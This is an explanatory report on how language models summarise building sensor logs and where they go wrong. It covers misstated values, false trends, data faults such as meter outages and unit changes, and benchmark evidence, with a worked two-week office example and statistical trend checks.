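# Language model summaries of building sensor data: misstated values, false trends and the risks of acting on generated energy advice

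## What building sensors record and how a language model comes to summarise it

A building automation system consists of the computers and controllers that run a building's heating, cooling, ventilation and other equipment and log their readings. Engineers have analysed these logs for years with charts, fixed rules and statistics. More recently, they have begun to give them to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a prompt. The model returns a few paragraphs on how the building ran, often with advice on saving energy. Research on this is new. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). One dates from 2023, 10 from 2024, 45 from 2025 and the other 10 from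 the first three months of 2026.

### What the log holds

A log consists of points, each of which is one measured or commanded quantity, such as a zone's temperature or a valve's position. A point's readings, in time order, form a time series. The system also stores a short description of each point, with its name, address, type and usually its unit.

Many of the time series a building records are not sensor measurements. Prabowo, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *BTS*, published three years of data from three Australian buildings, with 8,349, 851 and 5,347 time series. Besides sensor readings, these include alarms, commands, equipment statuses, control parameters and setpoints. A setpoint is the target value a controller tries to hold, such as 21 °C in a room. In the building with the fewest time series, less than a third come from sensors. Anyone writing a summary needs to distinguish setpoints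 from measurements, because a setpoint of 21 °C is not evidence that the room ever reached 21 °C.

Even a small system with 200 points, each logged every 15 minutes, produces 134,400 readings a week (200 points × 4 readings an hour × 24 hours × 7 days). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California ("Berkeley Lab") says the data platform for its own site has more than 25,000 data streams. At the same 15-minute interval, those would produce more than 16.8 million readings a week.

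Sensor names are another difficulty because installers make them up site by site. *A Unified Architecture for Data-Driven Metadata Tagging of Building Automation Systems* (2020) gives the examples of *SODA1R410B_ART*, *SDF_SF1_R282_RMT* and *Zone Temp 2 RMI204*, which are all air temperature sensors in different buildings. It adds that the unit can help where the name does not, since a point in degrees Celsius is presumably a temperature.

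Units and column names can also mislead. *A three-year dataset supporting research on building energy management and occupancy analytics* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes, column by column, one of the best documented logs in the field, from an office building at Berkeley Lab. The log has 337 points, read at intervals of one to 15 minutes. Outdoor temperatures are in Celsius and indoor ones in Fahrenheit. Two water flow columns have names ending in "gpm", for gallons per minute, but the documentation gives their unit as cubic feet per minute, which would make the flow about seven and a half times as large. The HVAC electricity columns also include electricity used by the building's lifts.

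About a third of the readings for plug-in equipment in the south wing are missing from the raw log. Luo and colleagues filled short gaps by drawing a straight line between the neighbouring readings and longer ones with statistical estimates, so the cleaned file has no gaps. This is ordinary good practice, but someone who sees only the column of numbers can't tell the estimates from the readings. Some of the recorded readings were also wrong. The sensors for mixed air (outdoor air blended with air returning from the rooms) were inaccurate because they had been poorly installed, and they were not replaced until early 2021, after the three years of data had ended.

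Prabowo and colleagues deliberately left their data uncleaned, and it contains patterns they could not explain. Several series are completely flat in the middle of one May, which might mean that values are missing. At the end of June, temperature readings and setpoint limits drop to zero together, and it is unclear whether this was intentional or a failure.

A log also leaves out most of what happens around the equipment. For about three weeks in 2018 and 2020, the outdoor-air dampers of the Berkeley office stayed closed against wildfire smoke. The damper readings show the closure but not the smoke. From March 2020 most of the staff worked from home, yet HVAC electricity did not fall noticeably. A reader with only the numbers would have had to guess why. Luo and colleagues attributed it to stricter ventilation requirements and the heating needed for the extra outdoor air.

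### Why few people read it

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Proving the Business Case for Building Analytics* describes facilities teams with so much data that they typically take no corrective action unless software stores, organises and ranks it. The ordinary operator's screen adds to the problem because, according to Berkeley Lab, it typically shows a floor plan with every zone's temperature at one moment, while a week of readings is much harder to retrieve.

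People who can interpret the data are also scarce. The US standards institute NIST reports that a shortage of HVAC workers already delays maintenance and repair, and Neubauer and colleagues write that most facility management teams lack the expertise to resolve faults and tune operation. Smaller buildings often have no automation system log. According to NIST, 60% of US commercial buildings above 50,000 square feet (about 4,600 square metres) have a building automation system, compared with 13% of those below that size, which make up roughly nine in ten commercial buildings. In many of these smaller buildings, a utility meter and a thermostat may be the only sources a model could summarise.

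### From the log to an action

The language model receives prepared data from the sensor log and writes a summary, often with advice. An operator reads this output and may act on it. Errors can enter at any step, including before the model writes anything.

Preparing the data means choosing the points and the period and putting them into a form the model can take. The first step is to label the points. Brick, an open standard vocabulary for building data, has 936 classes, and somebody has to assign each point to one of them. *Brick-DICL* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses language models for this. The system finds labelled points similar to the new one and shows them to a model, which guesses a class. It then fetches the 20 classes closest to that guess, and the model narrows them to five and then to three. Several models do this separately, and a point goes to a person if they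 disagree. The choice may be between classes as similar as supply air and return air, and nothing later flags a mistake. If a point is mislabelled, a sentence about return air will describe the wrong duct even though its figures are accurate.

The next step is to reduce the data, since a prompt shouldn't contain 134,400 numbers if a few hundred are enough. For *AI Generated Building Summary*, a student project at the University of Virginia, Kumar, Dixit and colleagues queried a sensor database for carbon dioxide, volatile organic compounds (vapours from products such as paints and cleaners) and occupancy. They gave ChatGPT the raw readings in some prompts and a compact table of computed statistics in others. They acknowledge that the table drops detail, but it supplies figures that the model would otherwise have to calculate.

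*X-BCD* (2026) describes a system that detects changes in people's routines from sensors in their homes. It first uses ordinary statistics to find typical patterns and label each change, for example as "drift" or "disappeared". A language model then puts only these results into words, without access to the raw log. The paper presents this as a way to keep the model from inventing patterns, but acknowledges that some risk remains.

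The model can get its figures in two ways. The simpler way is to put the readings, or statistics computed from them, in the prompt as text. The other is tool use, in which the model queries a database or runs code. *Integrating Large Language Models into Data-Driven Frameworks for Smart Meter Analytics*, by Gramegna, Bilenchi and colleagues, describes a prototype. In its design, smart meters record electricity use every 15 minutes and send the readings to a database. When an operator types a question, one software agent retrieves the relevant data, another can make forecasts, and a third decides which agent responds next. A language model then helps compose the answer that appears on the operator's dashboard. The prototype is intended for staff at electricity distributors and suppliers, but a building manager's system could work the same way.

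The model writes a summary of what happened. Advising someone what to do is a further step, but products often deliver the summary and the advice together. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Building Energy Management Control Systems* (Srivastava, 2025), a brief for the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, describes models that combine sensor and meter data with equipment manuals to produce insights and recommendations for facility managers. The brief calls human oversight essential.

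The operator is the person who runs the equipment and can follow the advice, check it or ignore it. An action may be a new setpoint, a changed schedule or a call to a technician. Srivastava, drawing on a case study of a retail chain, puts the usual cost of a technician's visit at $750 to $1,500.

### How a summary can be wrong

Four kinds of error can occur in the summary itself, and a fifth concerns the advice. The examples are invented.

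| Error | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated value | A number differs from what the log contains or implies | The log's highest demand is 212 kW and the summary gives 221 kW |
| False trend | The summary reports a rise, fall, cycle or anomaly that did not happen in the building | "Room temperatures climbed all week", when they stayed around 21.5 °C |
| Omission | An important event is in the data and missing from the summary | A boiler ran all weekend in an empty office and the summary leaves it out |
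| Unsupported cause | The summary states as fact an explanation that the data cannot tell apart from its rivals | "A leaking valve raised gas use", when colder weather would fit the readings equally well |
| Unsafe advice | Following the recommendation could harm people or equipment | "Close the outdoor-air dampers to save heat", in a crowded room where the air is already stale |

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent output that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. In summaries of building data, this includes misstated values, false trends and unsupported causes. Omission is a different failure, because every sentence in a summary that leaves something out may still be true.

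Of the first two kinds of error in the table, a misstated value is one that doesn't match the log, while a false trend is one that didn't happen in the building, even if it appears in the log. If a sensor drifts upwards for a month while the room stays the same, a summary that reports "a steady rise" matches the log but gives the operator false information about the room. Checking the summary against the database would not catch this error.

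Two of these errors have appeared in small trials. Gramegna and colleagues tested their prototype on one synthetic week of hourly readings, and the average it stated was off by about 1 to 2%. In the Virginia project, the figures were generally accurate, but some daily summaries produced with the plainest prompt left out the trend for one or more of the three quantities, even though the model had data on all three.

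### Who sells and uses such summaries

By late 2025 several large suppliers were selling or preparing such products. Srivastava lists Aria, an assistant from Trane's BrainBox AI that lets facility managers operate HVAC equipment by text or voice, and Schneider Electric's Resource Advisor Copilot, which answers questions about a company's energy data. In July 2026 the firm Noda launched AI agents for commercial buildings, which it pitched as a response to the shortage of building engineers (Russo, 2026, *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations*).

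Honeywell followed in October with Forge Cognition. According to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), the company says the product's agents verify alarms, spot emerging equipment problems and help operators find energy savings. Customers can run it in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, so the operator's role depends partly on which mode they choose. Honeywell is piloting the product at six sites, including a hotel in Dubai and a shopping mall in Singapore.

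R-Zero, another vendor, says it follows more than 97,000 live data streams and recommends corrective actions ranked by their financial effect. In Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026), the company reports finding $77,000 in "savings opportunities" at a New York office tower within 30 days of installation. That figure is the vendor's estimate of possible savings, not a measured saving. These announcements also tend to say "AI" without separating the language model from the product's other software, so they are weak evidence about the summaries.

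Independent accounts from users are rarer, and none of the studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed reports sustained use in routine building operation. Berkeley Lab does use language models to summarise the work history of a piece of equipment for its own facilities staff, drawing on work orders and equipment descriptions. This is arguably easier than summarising a sensor log, because the source material is already in words.

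### A two-week example

The table shows the electricity use of an invented office on the working days of two weeks. The example is small enough to check by hand. The 0 on the second Wednesday was caused by a meter outage.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 410 kWh | 421 kWh |
| Tuesday | 402 kWh | 416 kWh |
| Wednesday | 415 kWh | 0 kWh |
| Thursday | 408 kWh | 425 kWh |
| Friday | 398 kWh | 419 kWh |
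| Outdoor temperature, every day | 24 °C | 26 °C |
| Ventilation stops | at the usual time | one hour earlier, from Monday |

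## How readings reach the model and how values get misstated

A developer who wants a summary of the two office weeks can give the model the ten readings as text, a few statistics computed from them, or a chart. Each form loses different information. A model that can't run code must either copy each figure it states from the prompt or estimate it.

### Numbers as text

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or groups of digits from a fixed list. The model then produces its reply one token at a time.

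Many tokenisers build their list of tokens from the strings that occur most often in ordinary text, which suits words better than numbers. Depending on the tokeniser, 410 may be a single token while 410.5 becomes three or four, and the splits may not line up with hundreds, tens and units. Two nearly equal readings can therefore reach the model as quite different tokens. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) works around this by giving every number the same number of decimals, dropping the decimal point and putting a space between digits. The series 1.0, 20, 0.33 becomes "1 0 0 , 2 0 0 0 , 0 3 3", so each digit always has the same token, but the prompt is longer.

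The length of sensor data is already a problem. At roughly five tokens per reading, a week's 134,400 readings from a small building would take about 670,000 tokens. *KairosVL* (2026) reports that even a few hours of data at half-minute intervals used a prohibitive number of tokens. It also reports that the models copied out long stretches of the data while working on an answer, sometimes until they reached the limit on reply length. One response is to send fewer readings. *Use LLM to Analyze Sensor Data Stream*, a student project by Xu, Li and colleagues at the University of Virginia, gives the model a reduced set of power readings together with basic statistics. Without the statistics, the summary would miss a short peak that fell between the remaining points and understate the maximum.

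Models also do not always use everything in their prompts. *ARFBench* (2026), a test built on monitoring data from software systems, sorted 50 wrong answers by cause. In 42% of them, the model had ignored part of the data, such as whole channels. Another 48% were misreadings, including invented values and time ranges.

A model can take the highest reading from a list much more easily than the average. The highest reading is already there to find and copy, while the average usually has to be calculated. For the first office week, that means adding 410, 402, 415, 408 and 398 to get 2,033, then dividing by five to get 406.6 kWh. A point logged every 15 minutes produces 672 readings a week. Unless the model writes out the running total, it has to produce the first digit of the answer straight after the list, so the result is an estimate. It is likely to be close when the readings cluster around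 one level, as they do in the first week, and further off when they vary widely.

### Statistics computed beforehand

Ordinary code can calculate the averages and extremes first, so that the model only has to put them into words. The clearest evidence for this approach comes from *CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks on describing time series in words. While preparing training data, the team had a model write captions of a few sentences, with and without a block of background information that included the series' mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. With the block, 49 of 50 captions were factually accurate, compared with 5 of 50 without it. The block also contained units, places and dates, so the statistics may not account for all of the improvement.

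Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue for the same division of labour in *Decoupling Perception from Description*. They asked ten existing models to give statistics for 2,000 series without using tools. The best, GPT-5.4-nano, came within 25% of the right value only 31% of the time, and 21% of the time when the series had several variables. Many of the 169 statistics are obscure, which makes the test harder than summarising building data, and GPT-5.4-nano is a small model. But even the model that Feng and colleagues trained for the task reached only 36%. *T-SMART* (2026) treats the loss of precision in text as unavoidable and does every calculation in code.

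Summary statistics leave out information, including when things happened, so they can hide a meter outage. The second office week averages 336.2 kWh a day if the calculation includes Wednesday's zero reading, which is 17% below the first week. On the four days when the meter worked, the average was 420.25 kWh, about 3% above the first week. A model that receives only the two weekly averages cannot detect the outage and would report a large fall in electricity use. It would copy the computed figures correctly, but the report would be wrong because nobody had decided how to handle the zero when preparing the data.

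### A chart

Models that accept images can take a line chart instead. According to *KairosVL*, even a large, high-resolution chart takes only around 1,500 tokens. However, the model doesn't get the exact figures and has to estimate each value from the height of a line against an axis. *LLaTiSA* (2026) describes charts as good at conveying overall shape but numerically imprecise, so it adds a second image containing a table of the values.

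A plot's resolution can also affect how accurately a model reads it. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), GPT-4o answered 31% of questions about heart recordings correctly from a coarse plot and 44% from one with four times the resolution in each direction.

The evidence is mixed on whether models do better with charts or numbers. On the same heart recordings, GPT-4o did about equally well with a standard plot and with text (41.6% and 40.1%), while Gemma 3 27B did better with the plot (49.7% and 42.1%). *KairosVL* also found charts more accurate. But *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks* (2026) found the reverse for measurements over time. Replacing the plot with a table of numbers raised GPT-5.2's score from 36% to 49% and Claude's from 30% to 53%. The study attributes this to the timing of the observations, which made the plots ambiguous.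 Gaps in a building log could cause a similar problem if the plotting software draws a line straight across them.

In this kind of conflict, I would normally assume that whether to use a chart or a list depends on the task, and that seems the safest working assumption for buildings. A chart would suit a question such as whether demand climbed during the week, and a list would suit a question about Thursday's peak.

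In *CaTS-Bench*, removing the chart made little difference to most models' captions as long as the numbers stayed in the prompt. Printing the values on the chart helped much more than the curve did. Zhou and colleagues also asked models to match a list of numbers to one of four charts. People were right 95% of the time and GPT-4o 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. Including a chart in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model used it to write the description.

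### How often stated figures are right

The main task in *CaTS-Bench*, captioning a time series, is close to what a building summary requires. The series come from 11 public datasets on subjects such as border crossings, COVID cases and shop sales. Four language models drafted captions, and two of the researchers rewrote and checked them, which produced 1,746 reference captions. Each model under test receives the numbers, a chart and some background, but not the series' summary statistics.

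The numeric fidelity score measures how well a model's caption covers the numbers in the human-rewritten one, excluding dates. It is a weighted harmonic combination of recall (the share of those numbers that the model's caption contains) and accuracy (how precise the matching numbers are), which pulls the score towards the weaker of the two. Recall has a weight of 0.7 and accuracy 0.3, because Zhou and colleagues think a missing number is often more harmful than a small rounding difference. With a recall of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.9, a weighted harmonic mean gives 1 / (0.7/0.6 + 0.3/0.9), or about 0.67.

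A separate test checks the statistics stated in a caption. Another language model extracts any mean, maximum, minimum or standard deviation, and each figure counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value. Omitting a statistic does not lower a caption's score.

| Model | Mean correct | Maximum correct | Minimum correct | Numeric fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 0.739 |
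| GPT-5.1 | 92.6% | 100% | 99.9% | 0.820 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 0.783 |
| QwenVL | 49.6% | 78.8% | 60.1% | 0.544 |
| QwenVL, running code | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 0.637 |

The stronger models almost never misstate the highest or lowest value. Their errors are mostly in the mean, which they have to calculate, and having a model write code nearly eliminates those errors. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of code, because the QwenVL that wrote programs had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the one without code had 7 billion. The QwenVL with code also had a lower fidelity score than GPT-4o, so correct statistics did not make its captions complete.

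A 5% tolerance is loose for building data. If the highest demand is 212 kW and the summary gives 221 kW, the figure passes with an error of 4.2%. A summary that gives 22 °C for a room that averaged 21 °C also passes. Excluding the outage, the two office weeks differ by only about 3%, so a summary could swap their averages and still pass.

The series are also short, averaging 27 values, or little more than a day of hourly readings. Zhou and colleagues conclude that length does not affect how well models state the mean, but their breakdown for GPT-4o suggests that it might. GPT-4o got at least 98% of the means right in datasets where series averaged 12 values or fewer. It got 84% right for border crossings (about 22 values), 93% for crime (77) and 54% for COVID (72). Length can't be the only cause, because the crime and COVID series are similar in length. COVID case numbers swing widely, which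 may make their mean harder to estimate.

Standard deviation, which measures how far readings spread around their mean, gave the worst results, with GPT-5.1 correct 52% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 72%. Some of these errors may come from the scoring. Two formulas are in common use, one dividing by the number of readings and the other by one less. For ten readings or fewer, their results differ by more than 5%, so a correct calculation with the other formula is marked wrong. QwenVL with code got 96% right on the long crime series but only 3% on the demographic series, which had five values on average. Mismatched formulas are a likely explanation, because code calculates as accurately on short lists as on long ones.

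None of the human-rewritten captions describes sensor data, because that set leaves out the benchmark's air-quality series. Most of the models tested are also old. The caption results for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash appear only in an appendix, and GPT-5.1 does barely better than GPT-4o on the mean. *MMTS-BENCH* (2026) found a similarly small gain on multiple-choice questions about series given as text, where GPT-5 scored 45% on its minimal reasoning setting and GPT-4o scored 42%. That setting gives GPT-5 little room to work through a sum, so the result is weak evidence of what it can do with more time.

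### Finding the value at a given time

A summary that says when a peak occurred must match a value to a time. If the prompt gives only a start time and a list of values, the model must turn the time into a position and count to it. One *CaTS-Bench* question gives 62 hourly values starting at 22:00 on 12 July and asks for the value at 15:00 the next day. That is 17 hours later, so the answer is the 18th value, 17.71. One of the wrong options is the 17th value, 17.98. Checking only whether 17.98 appears in the log would miss the error, because it is the reading for 14:00.

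On long series like this one, models chose correctly about 20 to 35% of the time, and guessing would get 25%. Most did worse the further the time lay from the start. On series of only six values they reached roughly 50 to 57%. Zhou and colleagues also compared text, a chart and both together on six-value series:

| Model | Chart | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 58.7% | 46.7% | 54.7% |
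| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 46.7% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57.3% | 46.7% | 34.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42.7% | 33.3% | 38.7% |
| Gemma 27B | 58.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| LLaMA 90B | 44.0% | 44.0% | 38.7% |
| InternVL3 14B | 60.0% | 50.7% | 74.7% |
| InternVL3 38B | 46.7% | 33.3% | 76.0% |

Adding the numbers to the chart lowered the score for five of the eight models and raised it sharply for the two InternVL3 models. Smaller differences are weak evidence because each score is based on only 75 questions. GPT-5.1's 12-point gap between text and chart, for example, is a difference of nine questions.

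These scores probably understate what a model could do in practice. The model had to answer with a single letter, without any written working. The researchers had also made the benchmark harder by removing questions that another model, Qwen 2.5 Omni, answered correctly. In a test on questions from both groups, InternVL 2.5 got 72% of the removed questions right and 43% of those that were kept.

A developer can avoid the counting by printing the time next to each reading. *TS-Skill* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this in a test of 3,000 questions about synthetic series. Scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing would score about 0.25. DeepSeek-V3, working from text alone, scored 0.78 on questions about a particular time or event and 0.59 on questions that combine several periods, such as which day had the highest total. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also had a chart, scored 0.87 and 0.72. With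 times in the prompt, locating a reading was easier than adding up or comparing periods, which remained hard. GPT-5.4 with analysis tools had the best score on combining periods, 0.79.

Printed times help only if they are right. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Put the World Back*, deliberately attached wrong times to events. In one task, the model had to choose the missing event in a basketball game from the score table. GLM-5.3-Flash's accuracy fell from 97% to 87%, and it noticed the mismatch in only 1% of cases. In a harder task on the order of news events, its accuracy fell from 52% to 32%, and it noticed the mismatch in about a third of cases. A building log can contain the same kind of fault, such as when one controller's clock misses the change to summer time. The model may then assign a correct reading to the wrong hour without any warning in the summary.

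### Raw readings against statistics in building data

*Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, a 2025 paper by Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, compared types of input using simulated HVAC data. The data covered ten days of hourly readings from nine sensors, with refrigerant leaks, compressor faults and blocked filters. For each hour, GPT-4.1-nano classified the latest readings as normal or abnormal using a table of raw readings, a set of statistics (including averages, extremes and trend direction), or both.

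Lee and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that were right) and recall (the share of abnormal hours that raised an alarm). Answers based on statistics alone scored 0.84, those based on raw readings scored 0.79 to 0.81, and those based on both scored 0.79 to 0.83. They conclude that summarising the numbers first helps.

Statistics made the model raise more alarms, but the experiment can't show that they made it read the data better. With statistics, recall was 0.99, while precision and overall accuracy were both about 0.73. Those figures are possible together only if the model raised an alarm for nearly every hour. Roughly 72% of the hours were abnormal, so a program that flagged every hour would also get an F1 score of about 0.84. The simple rule-based program used for comparison scored 0.85, with perfect recall and the same low precision.

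Even with correct statistics, the model could still write incorrect sentences. In one published false alarm, it described an airflow of 1,000 as well above the previous maximum, which it also gave as 1,000. It had copied both numbers accurately but compared them incorrectly.

In a Virginia student project, Kumar and colleagues scored a week of ChatGPT's daily summaries of one university floor on their own 50-point scale. Summaries from the plain prompt with raw data averaged 38, and those from prepared statistics scored about the same. Adding background, such as normal carbon dioxide levels and how occupancy usually affects air quality, raised the average to 43. The students suggest that ChatGPT calculated the statistics itself when it had only the raw data. However, their "raw" data already consisted of hourly minimums, maximums and standard deviations, so the scores may have been similar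 because both prompts contained statistics. The project covered only seven days and one floor, and the students judged the summaries themselves, so the result is at most a hint that background information can matter as much as the format of the numbers.

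## How false trends and patterns arise

A summary can state every figure correctly and still describe a trend that never happened in the building. Sometimes the cause is a flaw in the log that would mislead even a careful engineer, and better data would fix it. In other cases, the readings are sound but the model describes a pattern they do not contain, such as a cycle in random numbers. Better data would not prevent this second kind of error.

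### Logs that mislead any reader

Many systems record a zero when a meter or its connection fails. Software can't delete every zero, because zero is a legitimate reading for a pump that is switched off. But it is not a legitimate reading for a whole office on a working day, when lights, computers and lifts always use some electricity. Other meters count upwards like a car's odometer, and the log stores the difference between successive readings. If such a meter loses its connection for a day, the log may show zero for that day and double the usual amount for the next, which looks like a shutdown followed by a surge.

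A stuck sensor repeats its last value, which can look like excellent control. Drift is harder to detect, especially when the drifting sensor also controls the equipment. Suppose a room sensor reads a little higher each week while the cooling system tries to hold 21 °C. The controller responds to the reading, so the log shows a steady 21 °C while the room gets colder and cooling uses more electricity. Only a second thermometer would reveal the fault.

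Changes in units produce sudden steps in the data. If a technician replaces a controller and the new one reports in Celsius, the reading for a room at 70 °F drops from 70 to 21. The change is less obvious when a meter switches from average power in kilowatts to energy in kilowatt-hours. At 15-minute intervals, its readings fall to a quarter of what they were, even though the building uses as much electricity as before.

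Clock changes cause smaller errors that are easier to believe. In a London office whose log uses Coordinated Universal Time, ventilation that starts at 07:00 local time appears at 07:00 in winter and 06:00 in summer. A summary could report that the ventilation has started an hour earlier since the end of March. If the log uses local time, the day when the clocks go forward has only 23 hours, so the daily total for a constant load is about 4% lower and the load appears to have fallen.

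Weather can cause a real rise or fall in energy use that is unrelated to how well the building runs. Short windows can also show a false trend when nothing has changed. Comparing each of five readings with every later one gives ten pairs, and if the readings are in random order, there is a 23% chance that at least eight pairs change in the same direction. Someone who looks at only one working week will therefore often see an apparent steady rise or fall.

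### The two-week example worked through

In the invented office, mean daily use rose by 3%, from 406.6 kWh in week 1 to 420.25 kWh in week 2. Counting the meter outage as zero use lowers the week 2 figure to 336.2 kWh and turns the rise into a 17% fall. A summary based on that figure may then present the false fall as an effect of the earlier ventilation stop.

Week 2 was also warmer, at 26 °C compared with 24 °C. Weather normalisation compares actual use with the use expected at the recorded temperature. Suppose earlier data from this office gave the following baseline:

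expected daily use = 370 + 6 × (outdoor temperature − 18)

The baseline gives 370 + 6 × 6 = 406 kWh for week 1 and 370 + 6 × 8 = 418 kWh for week 2. Actual use exceeded these values by 0.6 kWh in week 1 and 2.25 kWh in week 2. The standard deviation of the daily readings in week 1 was about 6.7 kWh, which implies a variation of about 3.3 kWh in a four-day mean (6.7 divided by the square root of four). The week 2 excess is smaller than both figures, so it is within ordinary variation. An accurate summary would state that electricity use rose by about 3%, roughly as expected from the warmer weather, and that one day's reading is missing.

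The order of these steps matters. An analyst who applies the baseline without first removing the outage compares 336.2 kWh with an expected 418 kWh. The false fall then grows from 17% to 20%, and it looks more trustworthy because the analyst has allowed for the weather.

The result also depends on the baseline. The means of the two weeks differ by 13.65 kWh, and at 6 kWh per degree the weather accounts for 12 kWh of that. At 3 kWh per degree it would account for only 6 kWh, leaving 7.65 kWh to explain. We can't tell which figure is right from two weeks at two temperatures, because the effects of anything else that changed between the weeks would be mixed up with those of the weather. The baseline has to come from a longer period with a range of temperatures, and needs its own error estimate.

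### Checks that decide whether a trend is real

A common check is to fit a straight line to the readings and compare its slope with the standard error, which measures how much the slope would vary by chance. For the nine valid days, with the working days numbered 1 to 10, the line rises by 1.8 kWh a day with a standard error of 0.8. The 95% range, about −0.2 to 3.8 kWh a day, includes zero, so the slope alone does not establish a trend.

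The Mann–Kendall test uses only the order of the readings. It compares each reading with every later one, counts a rise as +1 and a fall as −1, and adds these up to get S. Nine readings make 36 pairs. Here 26 rise and 10 fall, so S is 16. If the readings were in random order, S would be at least this far from zero about 12% of the time, above the usual 5% limit.

| | Outage counted as zero | Outage removed | Outage removed, expected use subtracted |
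|---|---|---|---|
| Slope (kWh per working day) | −10.8 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| Standard error of the slope | 14.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Rising and falling pairs | 28 and 17 | 26 and 10 | 17 and 19 |
| Mann–Kendall total S | +11 | +16 | −2 |

One bad reading turns the slope from a small rise into a steep fall, although the large standard error is a warning sign. The rank test is much less affected because it treats a zero as one low reading, no matter how far it is below the others. Once the analyst subtracts expected use, both measures are close to zero.

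Neither test is well suited to a sudden step, which is closer to what happened here. The weekly means differ by 13.65 kWh, more than three times the standard error of that difference (about 3.8 kWh). Energy use therefore very probably rose between the two weeks, even though a test for a gradual slope is inconclusive. Before choosing a test, the analyst has to decide whether "trend" means a steady change or a new level.

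These tests also assume that the readings are independent, and sensor readings usually are not. A room's temperature at 10:15 is close to its temperature at 10:00, so a week's 672 readings contain much less evidence than 672 independent measurements. An ordinary test would find a highly significant "trend" in a single warm afternoon. Using daily totals reduces the problem, and some versions of the Mann–Kendall test correct for it. A seasonal version compares Mondays with Mondays, which keeps the weekly cycle from being mistaken for a trend.

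Testing many sensor points also produces false trends in large systems. If software tests 200 points every week at the 5% significance level, about ten will appear significant by chance even when nothing in the building has changed. A model that receives this list will report it accurately, but those ten trends will be due to chance. Stricter significance thresholds help, as does checking whether a trend continues the following week.

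Requiring a minimum size of change also helps, because a trend can be statistically clear and still too small to matter. *TemporalBench* (2026), a set of test tasks on time series, recommends default thresholds for labelling changes, including at least 10 to 30 readings, depending on how often the data arrive, and a 10% change in the median. The office's two weeks of data meet neither threshold. The median rises by less than 3%, from 408 to 419 kWh, even with the zero left in.

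For single odd readings, *TemporalBench* uses a robust z-score with a limit of 3.5. This score measures a reading's distance from the median relative to the typical deviation from the median. By the usual formula, the outage scores about 37. Its ordinary z-score, based on the mean and standard deviation, is only 2.8 because the zero itself inflates the standard deviation. No reading in a set of ten can have an ordinary z-score above 2.85, so an alarm set at three standard deviations could never catch this outage.

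Ordinary software can run all of these checks first, without a language model, and add the results to prepared statistics like those associated with more accurate captions in the test by Zhou and colleagues.

### Expectations from text

Many offices fill up in the morning and use the most electricity in the afternoon, and language models learn from text that describes this pattern. An office that cools its rooms before dawn to use cheap electricity may peak at 5 a.m., but a model could still describe an afternoon peak because its training text usually does. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from tests in which researchers withheld the data.

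During the development of *MMTS-BENCH*, a language model wrote questions about real time series from a single prompt. Models answered about 57% of these questions correctly without seeing the series, compared with 37.5% for guessing, because the wording and general knowledge were often enough. A more structured procedure reduced the figure to 44%, and expert review reduced it to 35%. Prompts for building summaries contain many similar cues, since they usually name the type of building, the city and the month.

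Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, tested four language models that their developers had specially trained on time series. They asked the same questions with and without the data. On questions about patterns, accuracy changed as follows:

| System | With the series | Without the series |
|---|---|---|
| TimeOmni-1 | 60.5% | 52.8% |
| ChatTS | 59.9% | 59.2% |
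| Time-MQA | 55.1% | 44.0% |
| TimeOmni-VL | 58.4% | 58.9% |

Two of the systems, ChatTS and TimeOmni-VL, were as accurate without the time series as with it, although the data did affect their answers. Removing the series changed 31% of ChatTS's answers and 48% of TimeOmni-VL's, but about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Chen and colleagues also checked the explanations from two of the systems, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. It rated only about half of the claims about the series as supported by the data. One explanation correctly gave the sizes of two swings as 14 and 7.29 but then identified the second as larger. All four systems are built on small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest general models. They do show that specialised training on time series does not guarantee that a description comes from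 the data.

### Pressure to report something

A request such as "describe this week's trends" implies that there are trends. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such wording by giving five models series of five whole numbers and asking each model to explain "the regularity" in one sentence. Some series followed simple rules, such as adding the same number each time, and 100 were random.

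Every model correctly explained every series with constant steps. For the random series, the models identified the numbers as random in only 12.8% of cases on average. In another 14%, they gave a rule that fit. The remaining answers, about 73%, described patterns that did not fit the numbers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gave especially inventive explanations, based on atomic numbers, football players and tarot cards.

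Ishikawa and colleagues then told the models they could answer "random" if they found no significant regularity. The share of random series that the models called random rose to 75.8%. Four of the five models reached 83% or more, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only from 17% to 30%. This suggests that much of the problem came from the request rather than an inability to recognize that the numbers had no pattern. o3, which also judged the answers, rejected almost half of its own explanations of the random series.

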